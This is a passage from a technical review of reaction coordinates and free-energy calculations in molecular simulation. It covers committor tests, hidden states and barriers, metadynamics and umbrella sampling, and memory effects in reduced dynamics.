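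Chodera and Pande say that passing is necessary but not sufficient, because the test compares averages. In the two-peaked example, if the barrier is symmetric, the formula predicts 0.5 at the top and the recording also gives 0.5, so the coordinate passes at that point even though it misidentifies every transition state. The test also cannot distinguish two routes that look alike along s. It is best used to reject coordinates, particularly when making a histogram is impossible.

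### Accurate rates from a poor predictor

A coordinate can predict individual committors poorly and still give the right rate. Naguszewski and Quigley (2026), in *Learned Committors as Reaction Coordinates for Nucleation Rates*, showed this for the Ising model on a 64-by-64 grid, using the number of spins in the largest up cluster as a simple coordinate. To measure how much this coordinate missed, they ran 4,096 simulations from each of about 2,000 configurations per condition, enough to estimate each committor to within 0.01, and trained a neural network to reproduce these estimates.

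They then built a rate model from each coordinate. They cut the coordinate into bins, measured how often the system moved from one bin to another over a fixed lag time, and calculated the average time to go from the down state to the up state. Both coordinates gave rates consistent with direct simulation over the whole range of conditions, although cluster size did somewhat worse where nucleation was fastest.

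For individual configurations, fewer than 5% of the network's predictions were off by more than 2.5 percentage points under any condition, while predictions from cluster size were off by that much far more often. In one configuration, the true committor was 0.481, the network predicted 0.487 and cluster size predicted 0.226. The grid held more than one cluster, close enough together to merge, but the cluster-size coordinate counts only the largest.

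The errors largely cancel, so they have little effect on the rate. Cluster size underestimates the committor for some configurations and overestimates it for others, but it follows the average trend, and the rate model uses only averages. The lag time probably helps too. Naguszewski and Quigley lengthened it until the model's slowest time scale stopped changing, which allows time for the effects of details missing from cluster size to fade.

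Naguszewski and Quigley conclude that a coordinate for calculating rates must reliably separate the two states but need not give the right committor for every configuration. This is convincing for their system but less safe as a general rule, because the errors may not cancel in a molecule with several competing routes. They also mention that cluster size is known to fail for crystals with competing forms. The method of calculating the rate matters too, because a coordinate that works in a binned model may still fail badly in transition state theory.

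### What counts as good enough

A coordinate is good enough for estimating a rate if it separates the states and the resulting model gives the right transition times. If transitions are frequent enough to simulate, a researcher can check this directly. Otherwise, they can check that the estimated times do not change with the lag time. A wide committor histogram suggests a problem but does not rule out the coordinate for this purpose.

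An explanation of the mechanism has to meet a higher standard. A claim that certain variables determine whether the molecule reacts applies to individual configurations, so it needs narrow histograms, preferably at several stages of the transition. A narrow histogram shows that the chosen variables contain the necessary information, but other variables that change with them may contain it too. For example, Mori and colleagues note that certain distances between atoms can also describe the change in alanine dipeptide that φ and θ describe.

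All of these tests depend on which configurations have been sampled. If a second route accounts for 0.3% of the equilibrium configurations at the transition value, a sample of 1,000 independent configurations will miss it about one time in twenty. Real samples are often much worse. When a high barrier separates the two routes, a restrained simulation that starts on one side may never cross to the other, so all of its configurations may come from the same route. Aimless shooting has the same weakness, because each new trajectory starts from a point on the last successful one. In these cases, even a very narrow histogram puts no limit on how much of the reaction follows another route.

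## How a low-dimensional free-energy surface can hide states and barriers

Even if a simulation has run long enough to visit every state and route in the right proportions, its free-energy surface can mislead, because F(s) depends only on P(s), the total probability of all the configurations that share a value of s. If two states have the same value of s, they appear as one valley, however high the barrier between them. If their ranges of s partly overlap, both valleys may be visible, but the barrier between them will look too low.

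### How overlap shrinks a barrier

On a hypothetical map, two valleys run east to west with a ridge between them. The northern valley extends from kilometer 0 to 6 and the southern one from kilometer 4 to 10. The only pass over the ridge is at kilometer 5. If s is the east–west position, the sum at s = 5 includes the pass, the eastern end of the northern valley and the western end of the southern one.

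If the floor of the northern valley has a weight of 1, the pass, which is 10 kT higher, has a weight of e⁻¹⁰, or about 0.00005. At the same s, the ends of the two valleys have a combined weight of e⁻³, or about 0.05. The total is almost exactly e⁻³, so the plot shows a barrier of 3 kT instead of the real 10 kT. Since the waiting time grows as e^(ΔF/kT), a rate based on the plot is too high by a factor of e⁷, or about 1,100.

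In this example, only about one in 1,100 configurations at s = 5 is on the pass. Nearly all the others lie in one valley or the other and would stay there, so a committor histogram would have two peaks, as it does for table salt in water. The free-energy curve alone can't reveal this problem, because a smooth 3 kT hump looks the same whether it comes from a low pass or from a high pass that shares its value of s with parts of the valleys.

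### States missing from folding landscapes

Krivov and Karplus (2004), in *Hidden complexity of free energy surfaces for peptide (protein) folding*, looked for this effect in a 16-residue peptide from streptococcal protein G, a hairpin that researchers use as a model of folding. They built a disconnectivity graph from a long equilibrium trajectory in which the peptide folded and unfolded. This graph is a tree in which each branch ends at a basin, and two branches join at the height of the lowest barrier between their basins. It had several basins of low free energy within the unfolded state. Yet when they projected their results onto progress variables, they got the same simple surfaces as earlier studies of the hairpin.

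The peptide also folded with exponential kinetics, meaning that its chance of folding in the next instant did not depend on how long it had been unfolded. A molecule with many unfolded basins can behave the same way if it moves among them much faster than it folds, so exponential kinetics don't show that the peptide had a single unfolded state.

In *Analysis of the Free-Energy Surface of Proteins from Reversible Folding Simulations*, Allen, Krivov and Paci (2009) simulated part of the λ-repressor protein, a bundle of five helices. Their simplified model had one particle per residue, and only residues that touch in the folded structure attracted each other. In 30 microseconds at the melting temperature, the model folded more than 600 times. They projected the trajectory onto Q, the fraction of native contacts, and onto RMSD, the deviation from the folded structure. Each free-energy curve had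 two valleys, but the folded state was slightly more stable on the RMSD curve and slightly less stable on the Q curve. Plotting both variables together still showed only two states.

Allen and colleagues grouped the configurations by how the model moved among them and found five states: one unfolded, two intermediate and two folded. In the intermediates, the fifth helix had usually formed but had separated from the rest of the bundle. The two folded states differed mainly in a loop between the second and third helices, where, for example, residues 37 and 42 were in contact 33% of the time in one state and 79% in the other. Q counts contacts over the whole protein, so a few contacts in one loop hardly change it, and the two states overlap on the plot even though a barrier of about 3 kT separates them.

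Poor sampling does not explain the missing states. Allen and colleagues repeated the analysis on each half of the trajectory and got identical networks, with populations that differed by at most 10%. The hidden states also affected folding speed. The model folded mainly along two parallel routes, each through its own intermediate, and removing these features from the model cut the folding rate by more than half. The original model's folding times still fitted a single exponential, because the slow step was crossing the roughly 5 kT barrier between the unfolded state and the intermediates. Allen and colleagues conclude that if the real protein behaves like the model, measuring its folding times would not reveal the intermediates or the parallel routes.

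One-dimensional curves can hide routes in other models too. *The Wako-Saitô-Muñoz-Eaton Model for Predicting Protein Folding and Dynamics* describes calculations on the B domain of protein A, a three-helix bundle. The domain appears to have two states and a single transition along one coordinate, but using separate coordinates for different parts of the protein reveals two major folding pathways.

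A projection that loses states can still predict the folding rate well. In *Reduction of All-Atom Protein Folding Dynamics to One-Dimensional Diffusion*, Zheng and Best analyzed all-atom simulations of ten small proteins in water and found that diffusion along Q alone reproduced the folding rates and the durations of the transition paths. This is consistent with the λ-repressor results, because if the hidden states exchange quickly and the coordinate captures the slowest step, the overall rate may come out right even though the curve shows the wrong number of states.

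### Changing the curve by relabelling the coordinate

Overlap depends on which configurations share a value of s. But the curve can change even when no configurations are regrouped. Let u be a relabelling of s that keeps the configurations in the same order, such as the logarithm of a distance. The probability in a small interval must be the same under either label, so P(u)|du| = P(s)|ds|. Taking the logarithm gives

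F(u) = F(s) − kT ln|ds/du|

If s is a distance and u = ln s, then ds/du = s. Plotting the free energy against u instead of s therefore lowers a point at 3 nanometers by 2.3 kT relative to a point at 0.3 nanometers. If one point is the top of a barrier and the other is the bottom of a valley, this shift changes the naive rate estimated from the barrier height by a factor of ten, even though the molecule's behavior is the same.

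A more extreme relabelling removes the barrier completely. Let u be the percentile of s, meaning the fraction of equilibrium configurations with a value below s. A tenth of the configurations then lie in each tenth of the range of u, so P(u) is constant and F(u) is flat, whatever the shape of F(s).

The barrier has moved into the diffusion coefficient, which changes under relabelling as

D(u) = D(s) · (du/ds)²

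For percentiles, du/ds equals P(s). If D(s) is constant, D(u) is therefore lower at the top of a 10 kT barrier than on the valley floor by a factor of e²⁰, about 500 million. The system takes as long to cross the barrier when described by u as when described by s.

The waiting time itself does not depend on the label. *Pathways to self-organization* (2016) derives it, for a high barrier, as a product of two integrals:

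waiting time ≈ ∫ (e^(F/kT)/D) ds over the barrier × ∫ e^(−F/kT) ds over the valley

Substituting the rules for F(u) and D(u) leaves both integrals unchanged. A barrier height read off a plot uses only F at two points, so it has no physical meaning unless D along that coordinate is also specified.

In *How the diffusivity profile reduces the arbitrariness of protein folding free energies*, Hinczewski, von Hansen and colleagues (2010) simulated a 12-residue helix-forming peptide for 1.1 microseconds with about 1,500 water molecules. They plotted the free energy from that one trajectory along five coordinates. The curve for RMSD from a perfect helix had two barriers and an intermediate state, while the curves for two coordinates based on the lengths of the helix's hydrogen bonds had no barriers. The diffusivity D also varied, falling by a factor of ten near the intermediate on the RMSD coordinate.

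They then relabelled each coordinate to make D constant. The curves became much more alike, and so did the folding times calculated from them. However, the coordinates still fell into two groups that agreed internally: the three that compare the peptide with its folded shape, and the two that measure only its size. The size measures order some configurations differently from the RMSD, and relabelling cannot change that order. Hinczewski and colleagues suggest that differences between coordinates may also explain why experiments give conflicting results about whether certain proteins have a folding barrier, since each technique measures a different variable.

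For a chemical reaction, Dietschreit, Diestler and colleagues (2022), in *From Free-Energy Profiles to Activation Free Energies*, derive a barrier height that does not change under relabelling:

ΔF‡ = −kT ln [ P(s‡) · λ / P(reactant) ]

Here P(s‡) is the probability density at the dividing surface, and P(reactant) is the total probability of the reactant state, whereas the usual method uses only the lowest point of the reactant valley. λ is the thermal de Broglie wavelength, which depends on the effective mass of the motion along s and is averaged over the dividing surface. Relabelling s as u multiplies P(s‡) by |ds/du| and λ by |du/ds|, so their product stays the same.

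This formula does not correct for overlap, because it requires a coordinate that properly separates reactants from products. It also gives the transition state theory rate, so it still counts failed crossings as reactions. Dietschreit and colleagues found that the choice of coordinate had little effect on the free-energy difference between reactants and products but a large effect on the activation free energy.

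### Principal components and random diffusion

Many researchers use principal component analysis to choose the coordinates. The first component is the direction in which the configurations vary most, and each later one captures the most remaining variation. The largest motion in a molecule need not be the slowest, so two states that differ by a small, slow rearrangement can overlap completely on a plot of free energy over the first two components. The plot still looks objective because nobody picked the variables by hand.

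In *How Adequate Are One- and Two-Dimensional Free Energy Landscapes for Protein Folding Dynamics?*, Maisuradze, Liwo and Scheraga (2009) applied principal component analysis to coarse-grained folding simulations of the B domain of protein A, the same three-helix bundle as above. By building free-energy landscapes over more components, they showed that one or two are not always enough to describe how the protein folds.

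Berk Hess had found a different problem in 2000. In many simulations of large proteins, the first few principal components, plotted against time, look like cosine waves. Hess derived the principal components of random diffusion in many dimensions, with no states or barriers, and found that they are almost perfect cosines. Hess (2004), in *ED analysis*, a message to users of a simulation program, gives the first two for a run of length T:

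p₁(t) = A cos(πt/T)

p₂(t) = (A/2) cos(2πt/T)

The first two principal components, p₁ and p₂, trace an arc when plotted against each other, which is easy to mistake for a curved pathway between two states. Since p₁ moves slowly near its turning points and quickly through the middle, its histogram has two peaks. The free energy computed from this histogram has a hump in the middle, about 2 kT above the values at 99% of the amplitude, although the true landscape is flat. Principal components are usually checked by the share of the variation they explain, but this check does not reveal the error. If the amplitudes continue as A/3, A/4 and so on, the first component explains 61% of the variation and the first two explain 76%.

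This false barrier comes from a run that is too short, so it would disappear with full sampling. Cosine-shaped components are a useful sign that a simulation has not converged, but their absence does not indicate whether states overlap.

### Kinetic networks

Allen and colleagues found the five states of λ-repressor with a kinetic network, which groups configurations by how the system moves between them. *Exploring the Free Energy Landscape* builds such a network by dividing the space of configurations into small cells, counting how often the trajectory hops from each cell to each other cell in a fixed time interval, and converting the counts into probabilities. Starting from any cell, the method then follows the most probable hop out of each cell it reaches until it arrives at a local minimum. All the cells whose paths end at the same minimum form one basin.

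The procedure gave six basins for alanine dipeptide. A researcher can calculate dwell times and rates from the hop probabilities between basins, and free-energy differences from the basin populations, without using a projected curve.

A network needs a trajectory that has sampled all the basins and the transitions between them. The time interval must be long enough for memory effects to fade, but a longer interval also merges basins. In a toy landscape with six basins, *Exploring the Free Energy Landscape* found that only two remained when the interval was long enough, and an even longer interval would leave only one.

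The cells can also hide states. If one cell contains two states, even an "unprojected" network merges them, just as a histogram would. The alanine dipeptide network used cells on the map of φ and ψ, so it cannot separate configurations that differ only in the dihedral angle θ or in the arrangement of the water. Allen and colleagues used more information, grouping configurations by distances between selected pairs of atoms, but someone still had to choose the pairs.

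### Cut-based profiles

A cut-based profile gives a one-dimensional curve that relabelling cannot change. Krivov (2011), in *Optimal Dimensionality Reduction of Complex Dynamics*, defines it by counting. For each value of s, let N(s) be half the number of times the trajectory crosses that value from one recorded frame to the next. The profile is

F_C(s) = −kT ln N(s)

Relabeling s without changing the order of its values doesn't change which moves count as crossings, so the cut-based profile F_C keeps its height at every point. For diffusive motion, N(s) is proportional to P(s)·√D(s). Comparing F_C with the ordinary profile therefore gives D, and a researcher can then relabel s to make D constant.

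Counting crossings also gives a way to rank coordinates. A trajectory that goes from one state to the other has to cross every value in between, so each of these values has at least as many crossings as there are transitions. With a poor coordinate, the overlapping parts of the valleys add crossings that are not part of a transition, which lowers the profile. The best coordinate is therefore the one with the highest cut-based profile.

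Krivov tested this on chess, where the committor is the probability that White will win. The data were 10,000 decisive games that a chess program had played against itself. Krivov's first coordinate was the kind of evaluation function chess programs use, a weighted sum of material and other features of the position. In ordinary diffusion, the typical displacement grows as the square root of time, an exponent of 0.5. For this coordinate the exponent was only about 0.3, a sign that its current value left out information relevant to the future. Krivov then adjusted the weights to raise the profile. The profile near equality rose by only about 0.3 kT, but the exponent reached about 0.5. The winning probabilities calculated from the new profile matched the recorded results, while those from the original function clearly did not.

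The optimization can reweight the features in the formula but cannot add missing ones. Krivov could not analyze moves 24 to 38 of a famous game between Garry Kasparov and Veselin Topalov, which begin with a rook sacrifice, because the evaluation function is inaccurate for such positions. A molecular coordinate has the same weakness if the list of candidate distances omits the one that matters.

Krivov, Muff and colleagues (2008) used the probability of folding as a coordinate for a 20-residue peptide in *One-Dimensional Barrier-Preserving Free-Energy Projections of a β-sheet Miniprotein*. The 20 microseconds of simulation contained about 100 unfolding and refolding events, according to the University of Zurich's *Folding and unfolding of the three-stranded beta-sheet peptide Beta3s*. Although the unfolded state included partly helical shapes and traps in which one of the two hairpins had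 formed, the one-dimensional profiles showed the basins and barriers in detail.

A single line cannot represent parallel routes exactly, though. Allen and colleagues warn that when such routes exist, usually only the highest barrier on the profile is exact. They avoid this problem by building a separate profile between each pair of states they choose, which requires knowing that both states exist.

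### Spectral gaps

Another approach is to look for a coordinate that separates slow and fast motions as cleanly as possible. The eigenvalues of a transition probability matrix, which here lie between 0 and 1, can show how well they separate. The largest is always 1 and corresponds to equilibrium. Each of the others describes how quickly one pattern of departure from equilibrium fades, slowly if the value is near 1 and quickly if it is near 0. Two metastable states with quick motion inside each would give two eigenvalues near 1, a large gap, and then values near 0.

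In *Spectral Map for Slow Collective Variables, Markovian Dynamics, and Transition State Ensembles*, Rydzewski (2024) trained a model to maximize this gap, using a 100-microsecond simulation of FiP35, a small three-stranded protein, described by 595 distances between residues. With two learned coordinates, the gap reached 0.89 out of a maximum of 1, and the path of lowest free energy crossed a barrier of about 5 kT. Attempts to find three or more states gave almost no separation of time scales, so Rydzewski concluded that a single slow process dominates the folding.

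The method builds its matrix from the closeness and density of configurations in the learned space, not from counts of hops in the trajectory, so it assumes that closeness in that space is a good guide to the real motion. It also assumes a constant diffusion coefficient during training, although Rydzewski found afterward that letting it vary changed the landscape only slightly. The most important limit is that the gap separates processes by speed, so two folding routes with similar time scales can still look like one slow process. A large gap therefore does not rule out that FiP35's two hairpins can form in either order, as earlier studies had suggested.

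## Barriers hidden in variables left out of the simulation's bias

Overlapping states distort a free-energy surface even when the sampling is complete. Few simulations of interesting molecules sample completely, because they spend most of their time stuck behind barriers. Researchers therefore use enhanced sampling, in which they add an artificial energy, or bias, that makes rare values of a chosen collective variable common, and then correct the statistics for it. The bias acts only on that variable. If another slow variable also has to change, the simulation must still run long enough for that change to happen on its own, and the correction can't supply configurations that never appeared.

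### Umbrella sampling

Umbrella sampling dates from 1977 and holds the system at a series of points along s. Abrams and Bussi (2014), in *Enhanced sampling in molecular dynamics using metadynamics, replica-exchange, and temperature-acceleration*, describe the usual procedure. The researcher picks points s₁, s₂ and so on, and runs a separate simulation, or "window", for each one. A spring pulls s toward the chosen point:

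V_i(s) = ½κ(s − s_i)²

A window at the top of a barrier stays there and collects thousands of configurations that an ordinary simulation would almost never reach. The spring changes the probability of each value of s by a known factor, e^(−V_i/kT), so the researcher can divide it out. If P_i(s) is the histogram from window i, then

F(s) = −kT ln P_i(s) − V_i(s) + C_i

The constant C_i is unknown because each window gives only relative probabilities within its short stretch of s. Neighboring windows overlap, so the weighted histogram analysis method (WHAM) can find the constants that join the pieces with the least statistical error.

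### Metadynamics

Metadynamics builds its bias during a single run by adding small Gaussian hills at regular intervals, each centered on the current value of s. The hills pile up in the valley until the system crosses into the next one. Once all the valleys are full, the system moves freely along s, and the accumulated bias is an upside-down copy of F(s).

If every hill has the same height, the bias keeps fluctuating around the right answer. Barducci, Bussi and Parrinello (2008), in *Well-tempered metadynamics*, fixed this by shrinking the hills wherever the bias V(s) is already large:

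hill height = w₀ · e^(−V(s)/kΔT)

Here w₀ is the initial height and ΔT is an adjustable parameter with units of temperature. The bias now converges to −(1 − 1/γ)F(s), where γ = (T + ΔT)/T, so the system moves on the surface F(s)/γ instead of F(s). With γ = 10, a barrier of 15 kT falls to 1.5 kT.

That is roughly the barrier, about 9 kilocalories per mole, between C7eq and C7ax in their test on alanine dipeptide in vacuum. In Hédin and Lelièvre's unbiased simulation, one such crossing took 304 nanoseconds on average. With a bias on both φ and ψ, 6-nanosecond runs visited C7ax frequently and gave the correct free-energy difference of 2.2 kilocalories per mole within a few nanoseconds.

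### What the bias cannot speed up

Under a bias V(s), the probability of a configuration R is proportional to e^(−[U(R) + V(s)]/kT). Two configurations with the same s get the same extra factor, so the ratio of their probabilities does not change. A bias on s therefore does not change the height of a barrier between two groups of configurations at the same value of s.

Both methods therefore need everything outside s to relax quickly. *Combine Umbrella Sampling with Integrated Tempering Method for Efficient and Accurate Calculation* (2013) requires this for umbrella sampling and treats hidden barriers and parallel reaction paths as the same sampling problem. For metadynamics, Badanin and Rogacheva say in *On the Convergence of Metadynamics with Gaussian Hills* (2026) that the system must reach equilibrium quickly compared with the growth of the bias, and that slow variables outside s can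 prevent this.

Umbrella sampling can give the wrong free-energy difference when a hidden barrier separates two sides, 1 and 2, with free energies F₁(s) and F₂(s). If crossing the barrier takes a microsecond on average, a 100-nanosecond window has only about a 10% chance of crossing, so most windows sample only the side they started on. If the windows up to s = m are on side 1 and the later ones are on side 2, WHAM joins them at m as if the two sides had the same free energy there. The computed free-energy difference between the two ends is then wrong by F₁(m) − F₂(m).

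Researchers often prepare the windows by dragging the system along s, and the hidden variable tends to lag behind. During a forward drag, the system might not switch to side 2 until that side is already 3 kT lower, which makes the estimated increase in free energy from start to finish 3 kT too high. A backward drag makes the estimate too low. This dependence on the system's history is called hysteresis, and it always indicates an error because a true free energy doesn't depend on history.

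### A particle biased in one direction

Invernizzi and Parrinello (2019), in *Making the best of a bad situation*, illustrate the problem with a particle on a two-dimensional surface that has two valleys. They run well-tempered metadynamics on x alone. To cross between the valleys, the particle needs a rare fluctuation in y, and a bias on x cannot make that fluctuation come sooner.

Meanwhile, the simulation keeps adding hills. The particle goes well past the value of x where it should have crossed before it jumps to the other valley. By then the excess bias has made higher routes over the ridge accessible, so the particle generally does not follow the path of lowest free energy. The same excess keeps it from returning until new hills on the other side compensate. In a plot of x against time, no horizontal line separates the two valleys, because at some values of x the particle is in A at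 one time and in B at another.

As the hills shrink, the hysteresis fades and the calculation converges. The shape of each valley is nearly correct after the first few transitions, and almost all the remaining computer time goes into finding the valleys' relative heights.

The real molecule behaves similarly when Invernizzi and Parrinello deliberately bias the wrong angle. With a bias on φ, the simulation of alanine dipeptide converges in about 10 nanoseconds. With a bias on ψ alone, transitions start quickly, with the molecule first leaving the more stable valley after an average of 0.55 nanoseconds and the other after 0.16. But estimating the free-energy difference takes orders of magnitude more computation than with φ, even with their improved method.

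Omitting a variable does not always cause this much trouble. Barducci and colleagues modeled alanine dipeptide as a particle on its φ–ψ surface and biased only φ. They varied both how fast ψ diffused and the time scale of the bias over two orders of magnitude, and the calculation reached the same result in about the same time.

Slow convergence with hysteresis is the least harmful outcome, because the researcher can see it and keep the simulation running. A simulation can also settle on a stable but wrong free-energy profile. Even when the final free energy is right, the transitions may have followed a route that only the bias made accessible. Correcting the statistics recovers F(s), but those transitions still don't show how the unbiased molecule reacts.

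### Stable but wrong profiles for drugs in membranes

Feddersen and Biggin (2026), in *Umbrella Sampling Workflows for Fast-Converging PMF Calculations without Artificial WHAM Constraints*, calculated free-energy profiles for eight small molecules crossing two kinds of lipid membrane. Each profile used 76 windows of up to 100 nanoseconds, or 7.6 microseconds in total. The usual test is whether the profile stops changing as more data come in, and they added a physical one. Both halves of the membrane have the same composition, so the profile must be symmetric and have the same value in the water on either side. They accepted a profile only if both errors were below 1 kilocalorie per mole.

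One profile for the drug chlorpromazine appeared to have settled but failed this test. When they prepared the windows by dragging the molecule through the membrane, 4 of the 16 combinations of molecule and membrane still failed after 100 nanoseconds per window. All four passed when they placed the molecule directly in each window and gradually switched on its interactions with its surroundings. The simulation time per window and the analysis were the same, so preparing the windows by dragging had at least partly caused the failures.

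Some programs can force a profile to be symmetric, which hides the asymmetry that would reveal an error without correcting the error. Using short, 10-nanosecond windows and forced symmetry, Feddersen and Biggin got an average log partition coefficient of 6.7 for chlorpromazine in the cholesterol-free membrane, compared with 5.5 from converged profiles. The higher value overstates the drug's preference for the membrane about sixteenfold.

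### Two methods and two barriers for retinal

Checks within a single method can also miss an error. Ghysbrecht, Keller and Donati (2024), in *Accuracy of reaction coordinate based rate theories for modelling chemical reactions*, simulated retinal in vacuum as it twisted about a double bond. With the twist angle as s, umbrella sampling gave a barrier of 89 kilojoules per mole and metadynamics gave 99. These barriers differ by 4 kT, although the statistical errors were no wider than the plotted curves. Both methods estimated the same F(s), so at least one estimate was wrong.

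Changing the springs or the width of the hills made no noticeable difference. In metadynamics, however, the free-energy difference between the two ends of the reaction converged slowly, which suggested that the twist angle was correlated with some other variable. The obvious candidates were two angles that describe how the carbons of the double bond bend out of plane. These angles drift one way as the molecule twists, then jump back within a narrow range of twist at the top of the barrier.

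Ghysbrecht and colleagues therefore defined a new coordinate as progress along a curved path through the twist and both bending angles. The jumps disappeared, and the umbrella sampling barrier rose to 98 kilojoules per mole. But metadynamics gave a barrier 7 to 10 kilojoules per mole higher than umbrella sampling on both the old coordinate and the new one. They thought rotation about the neighboring single bonds was an unlikely cause and suspected the path's strong curvature, but did not settle the question. The two methods agreed only when the bias acted on all three angles.

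Neither method was consistently better. The reference value, an average wait of about 12 hours, came from a form of metadynamics that adds hills so slowly that almost none land on the barrier, which allows biased waiting times to be converted into real ones. The table compares this value with the waits calculated from each profile using a standard rate formula, Kramers' formula for moderate friction.

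| Coordinate | Wait from umbrella sampling | Wait from metadynamics |
|---|---|---|
| Twist angle | 3 minutes | 2 hours |
| Curved path | 6 hours | 5 days |

Metadynamics came closer to the reference rate for the twist angle, and umbrella sampling came closer for the path. With all three angles, both methods gave rates within a factor of four of the reference.

### Membrane pores and forced routes

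A pore in a lipid membrane begins as a thin thread of water between the lipids. *Simulations of Pore Formation in Lipid Membranes* (Awasthi and Hub, 2016) reports that the calculated free energy of forming a pore depends strongly on the reaction coordinate. *Probing a Continuous Polar Defect*, a later paper by Hub and Awasthi, introduced a coordinate that follows the formation of a continuous polar channel across the membrane. Free energies calculated along this coordinate converged rapidly, with no hysteresis between opening and closing.

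In *Free Energy of Membrane Pore Formation and Stability from Molecular Dynamics Simulations*, Rivel, Biriukov and colleagues (2025) tried an alternative collective variable that counts the lipid-tail atoms inside an imaginary cylinder through the membrane until a pore forms, then measures the pore's radius. Pores almost never open spontaneously in a simulation, but open ones close within tens to hundreds of nanoseconds. Rivel and colleagues simulated these closures without a bias and used them as a guide to how pores open naturally, assuming that opening follows the same path in reverse.

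The result depended strongly on the cylinder's radius. At 3 nanometers, the bias thinned the membrane considerably before any water channel formed. At 0.5 nanometers, a continuous channel never fully formed. Radii of 0.75 and 1.5 nanometers gave channels like those in the unbiased closures. With the 3-nanometer radius, the bias clearly created the route, but this was recognizable only because there were unbiased events for comparison.

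Rivel and colleagues settled on 1.2 nanometers and found no hysteresis when they reversed the procedure. Even with this coordinate, the all-atom windows took a long time to relax, so they discarded the first 150 of the 200 nanoseconds in each window.

### How much the usual checks can show

Forward and reverse runs test directly for hysteresis, and a disagreement between them is strong evidence of a problem. Agreement is weaker evidence that the profile is correct, because if the reverse run starts from the last configuration of the forward run and the hidden variable never moved, both runs stay on the same side of the hidden barrier and produce the same wrong profile.

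Repeated crossings are more reassuring, provided that the system changes state each time and doesn't just cover the range of s. Invernizzi and Parrinello suggest detecting crossings with a quantity other than the biased one, such as an average over the recent past. But their simulations with a bias on ψ crossed early and still converged slowly, so a few crossings do not establish the relative depth of the valleys.

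Independent runs help most when they start on different sides of the hidden barrier. Invernizzi and Parrinello ran 100 simulations with a bias on ψ, all started in the same valley. The standard metadynamics estimates, corrected for the bias, were systematically off until the runs had collected more data. Runs that share a starting state can share the error it causes, so agreement among them may not show that the estimate is accurate. Feddersen and Biggin's comparison of dragged and inserted molecules is a better test because the windows have different histories.

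### Remedies

If the missing variable is known, a researcher can bias it too, as Ghysbrecht and colleagues did for retinal. The computation required grows quickly with each added variable. Their one-dimensional rate models used 500 grid cells, and the three-dimensional one used 16,399. Abrams and Bussi point out that metadynamics has to sample the neighborhood of every point thoroughly, which can limit it to a few variables. Temperature-accelerated molecular dynamics can use more variables because it moves them as if they were at a higher temperature, but by itself it only explores their values and does not give the free energy.

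Adding more umbrella windows along the same coordinate, s, does not help. Invernizzi and Parrinello explain that two windows may overlap in s while their configurations lie on opposite sides of the hidden barrier.

Heating the system can help even when no one has identified the hidden variable. In replica exchange, several copies of the system run at different temperatures and periodically swap configurations. In simulated tempering, a single copy moves between temperatures. Feddersen and Biggin combined umbrella sampling with simulated tempering between 310 and 358 kelvin. With a suitable setting, this matched or beat ordinary umbrella sampling in 13 of 16 cases, but the results depended on that setting. For the anesthetic thiopental in the cholesterol-free membrane, ordinary umbrella sampling took 70 nanoseconds per window to converge. The combined method took 30 when the simulation spent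 40% of its time at 310 kelvin, but did not converge within 100 when it spent 20% of its time there.

The benefit also depends on the kind of barrier. A purely energetic hidden barrier that is 15 kT high at 310 kelvin is 13 kT high at 358 kelvin, so the system crosses it about seven times as often. A purely entropic barrier, where the system has to find a narrow passage, stays the same height in units of kT. In larger systems, swaps between temperatures succeed less often, so the temperatures must be more closely spaced, which requires more copies. One variant needs fewer copies because it scales interaction energies to imitate heating.

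Another approach uses a poor first run to find a better bias. In *A variational conformational dynamics approach to the selection of collective variables*, McCarty and Parrinello (2017) began with metadynamics on an equal mixture of alanine dipeptide's angles φ, ψ and θ. They corrected the trajectory for the bias and found the combination of angles whose correlation with its own past decayed most slowly. This combination was mostly φ, with contributions from ψ and θ. When they biased it in a second run, transitions became much more frequent.

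For a longer peptide with six angles, biasing one improved variable still left a slow process, so the simulation biased two. A 20-nanosecond run then gave better-converged results than an earlier replica-exchange calculation totaling 4 microseconds.

### Barriers that nobody suspects

Abrams and Bussi say that researchers generally discover a hidden barrier only after proposing that it exists and running a new calculation to test the idea. If a simulation never crossed the barrier, its data contain no configurations from the other side, and no analysis of those data can recover them.

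McCarty and Parrinello's method only partly avoids this problem. The first run has to make the transition at least occasionally, and the method searches only the variables the researcher has listed. Machine-learned coordinates can draw on much longer lists, but they too need data from both sides of the barrier.

Tempering is the most direct remedy because it can carry the system over a barrier that nobody has identified. But if the heated simulation also stays on one side of the barrier, the researcher gets no warning that the barrier exists.

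A committor histogram, made with the bias switched off, can show that a variable is missing but not which one. Bubnis (2020) used an exhaustive committor analysis to test and select coordinates for membrane pores before calculating the free-energy landscapes. Such a test covers only the barrier crossed in the biased simulation. If the bias forced the system over a high barrier when a lower one exists elsewhere, the coordinate can pass the test at the high barrier and still give the wrong mechanism.

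## The memory and noise that a reduced description leaves behind

The atoms that a collective variable leaves out still affect how it changes, and their present positions depend partly on its earlier values. An equation for that variable alone therefore has to include its past.

### Eliminating a hidden variable

Let x be a variable that a researcher records and y one that the researcher ignores:

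dx/dt = −a·x + b·y

dy/dt = b·x − k·y

The constant b couples the two variables, and k sets how quickly y settles after x moves. If we treat x(t) as known, the equation for y has the solution

y(t) = e^(−kt)·y(0) + b ∫₀ᵗ e^(−k(t−u))·x(u) du

Putting this into the equation for x gives

dx/dt = −a·x(t) + b² ∫₀ᵗ e^(−k(t−u))·x(u) du + b·e^(−kt)·y(0)

This equation no longer contains y(t), but y still affects x in two ways. The integral is a memory of past values of x, with weights that decay exponentially over a time of about 1/k. The last term is a force that depends on where y started. To someone who records only x, this force looks random, because it differs from run to run for no visible reason. In a real molecule, y also receives thermal kicks, whose effect on x decays with the same exponential.

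Integrating the memory by parts makes its physical meaning clearer:

dx/dt = −(a − b²/k)·x(t) − (b²/k) ∫₀ᵗ e^(−k(t−u))·x′(u) du + R(t)

In units where kT and the diffusion coefficients are 1, the term in x(t) is the force toward lower free energy along x. The integral is now a friction that depends on past velocities x′. R(t) is the force that arises because y did not start at its average value for the initial x.

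Setting a = 2 and b² = k makes the free-energy curve x²/2 for every k, so we can compare a fast y with a slow one on the same curve. In every run, x starts at 1. Without memory, the equation is dx/dt = −x plus noise, and the average of x falls to 0.37 after one unit of time. With a fast y (k = 100), the full equations also give 0.37, whether y starts at its average for x = 1 or one standard deviation below. With a slow y (k = 0.1), they give 0.56 from the average start and 0.15 from the lower one. After five units of time, the memoryless equation predicts 0.007, while the full equations with a slow y give 0.41 from the average start and 0.02 from the lower one.

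### The Mori–Zwanzig identity

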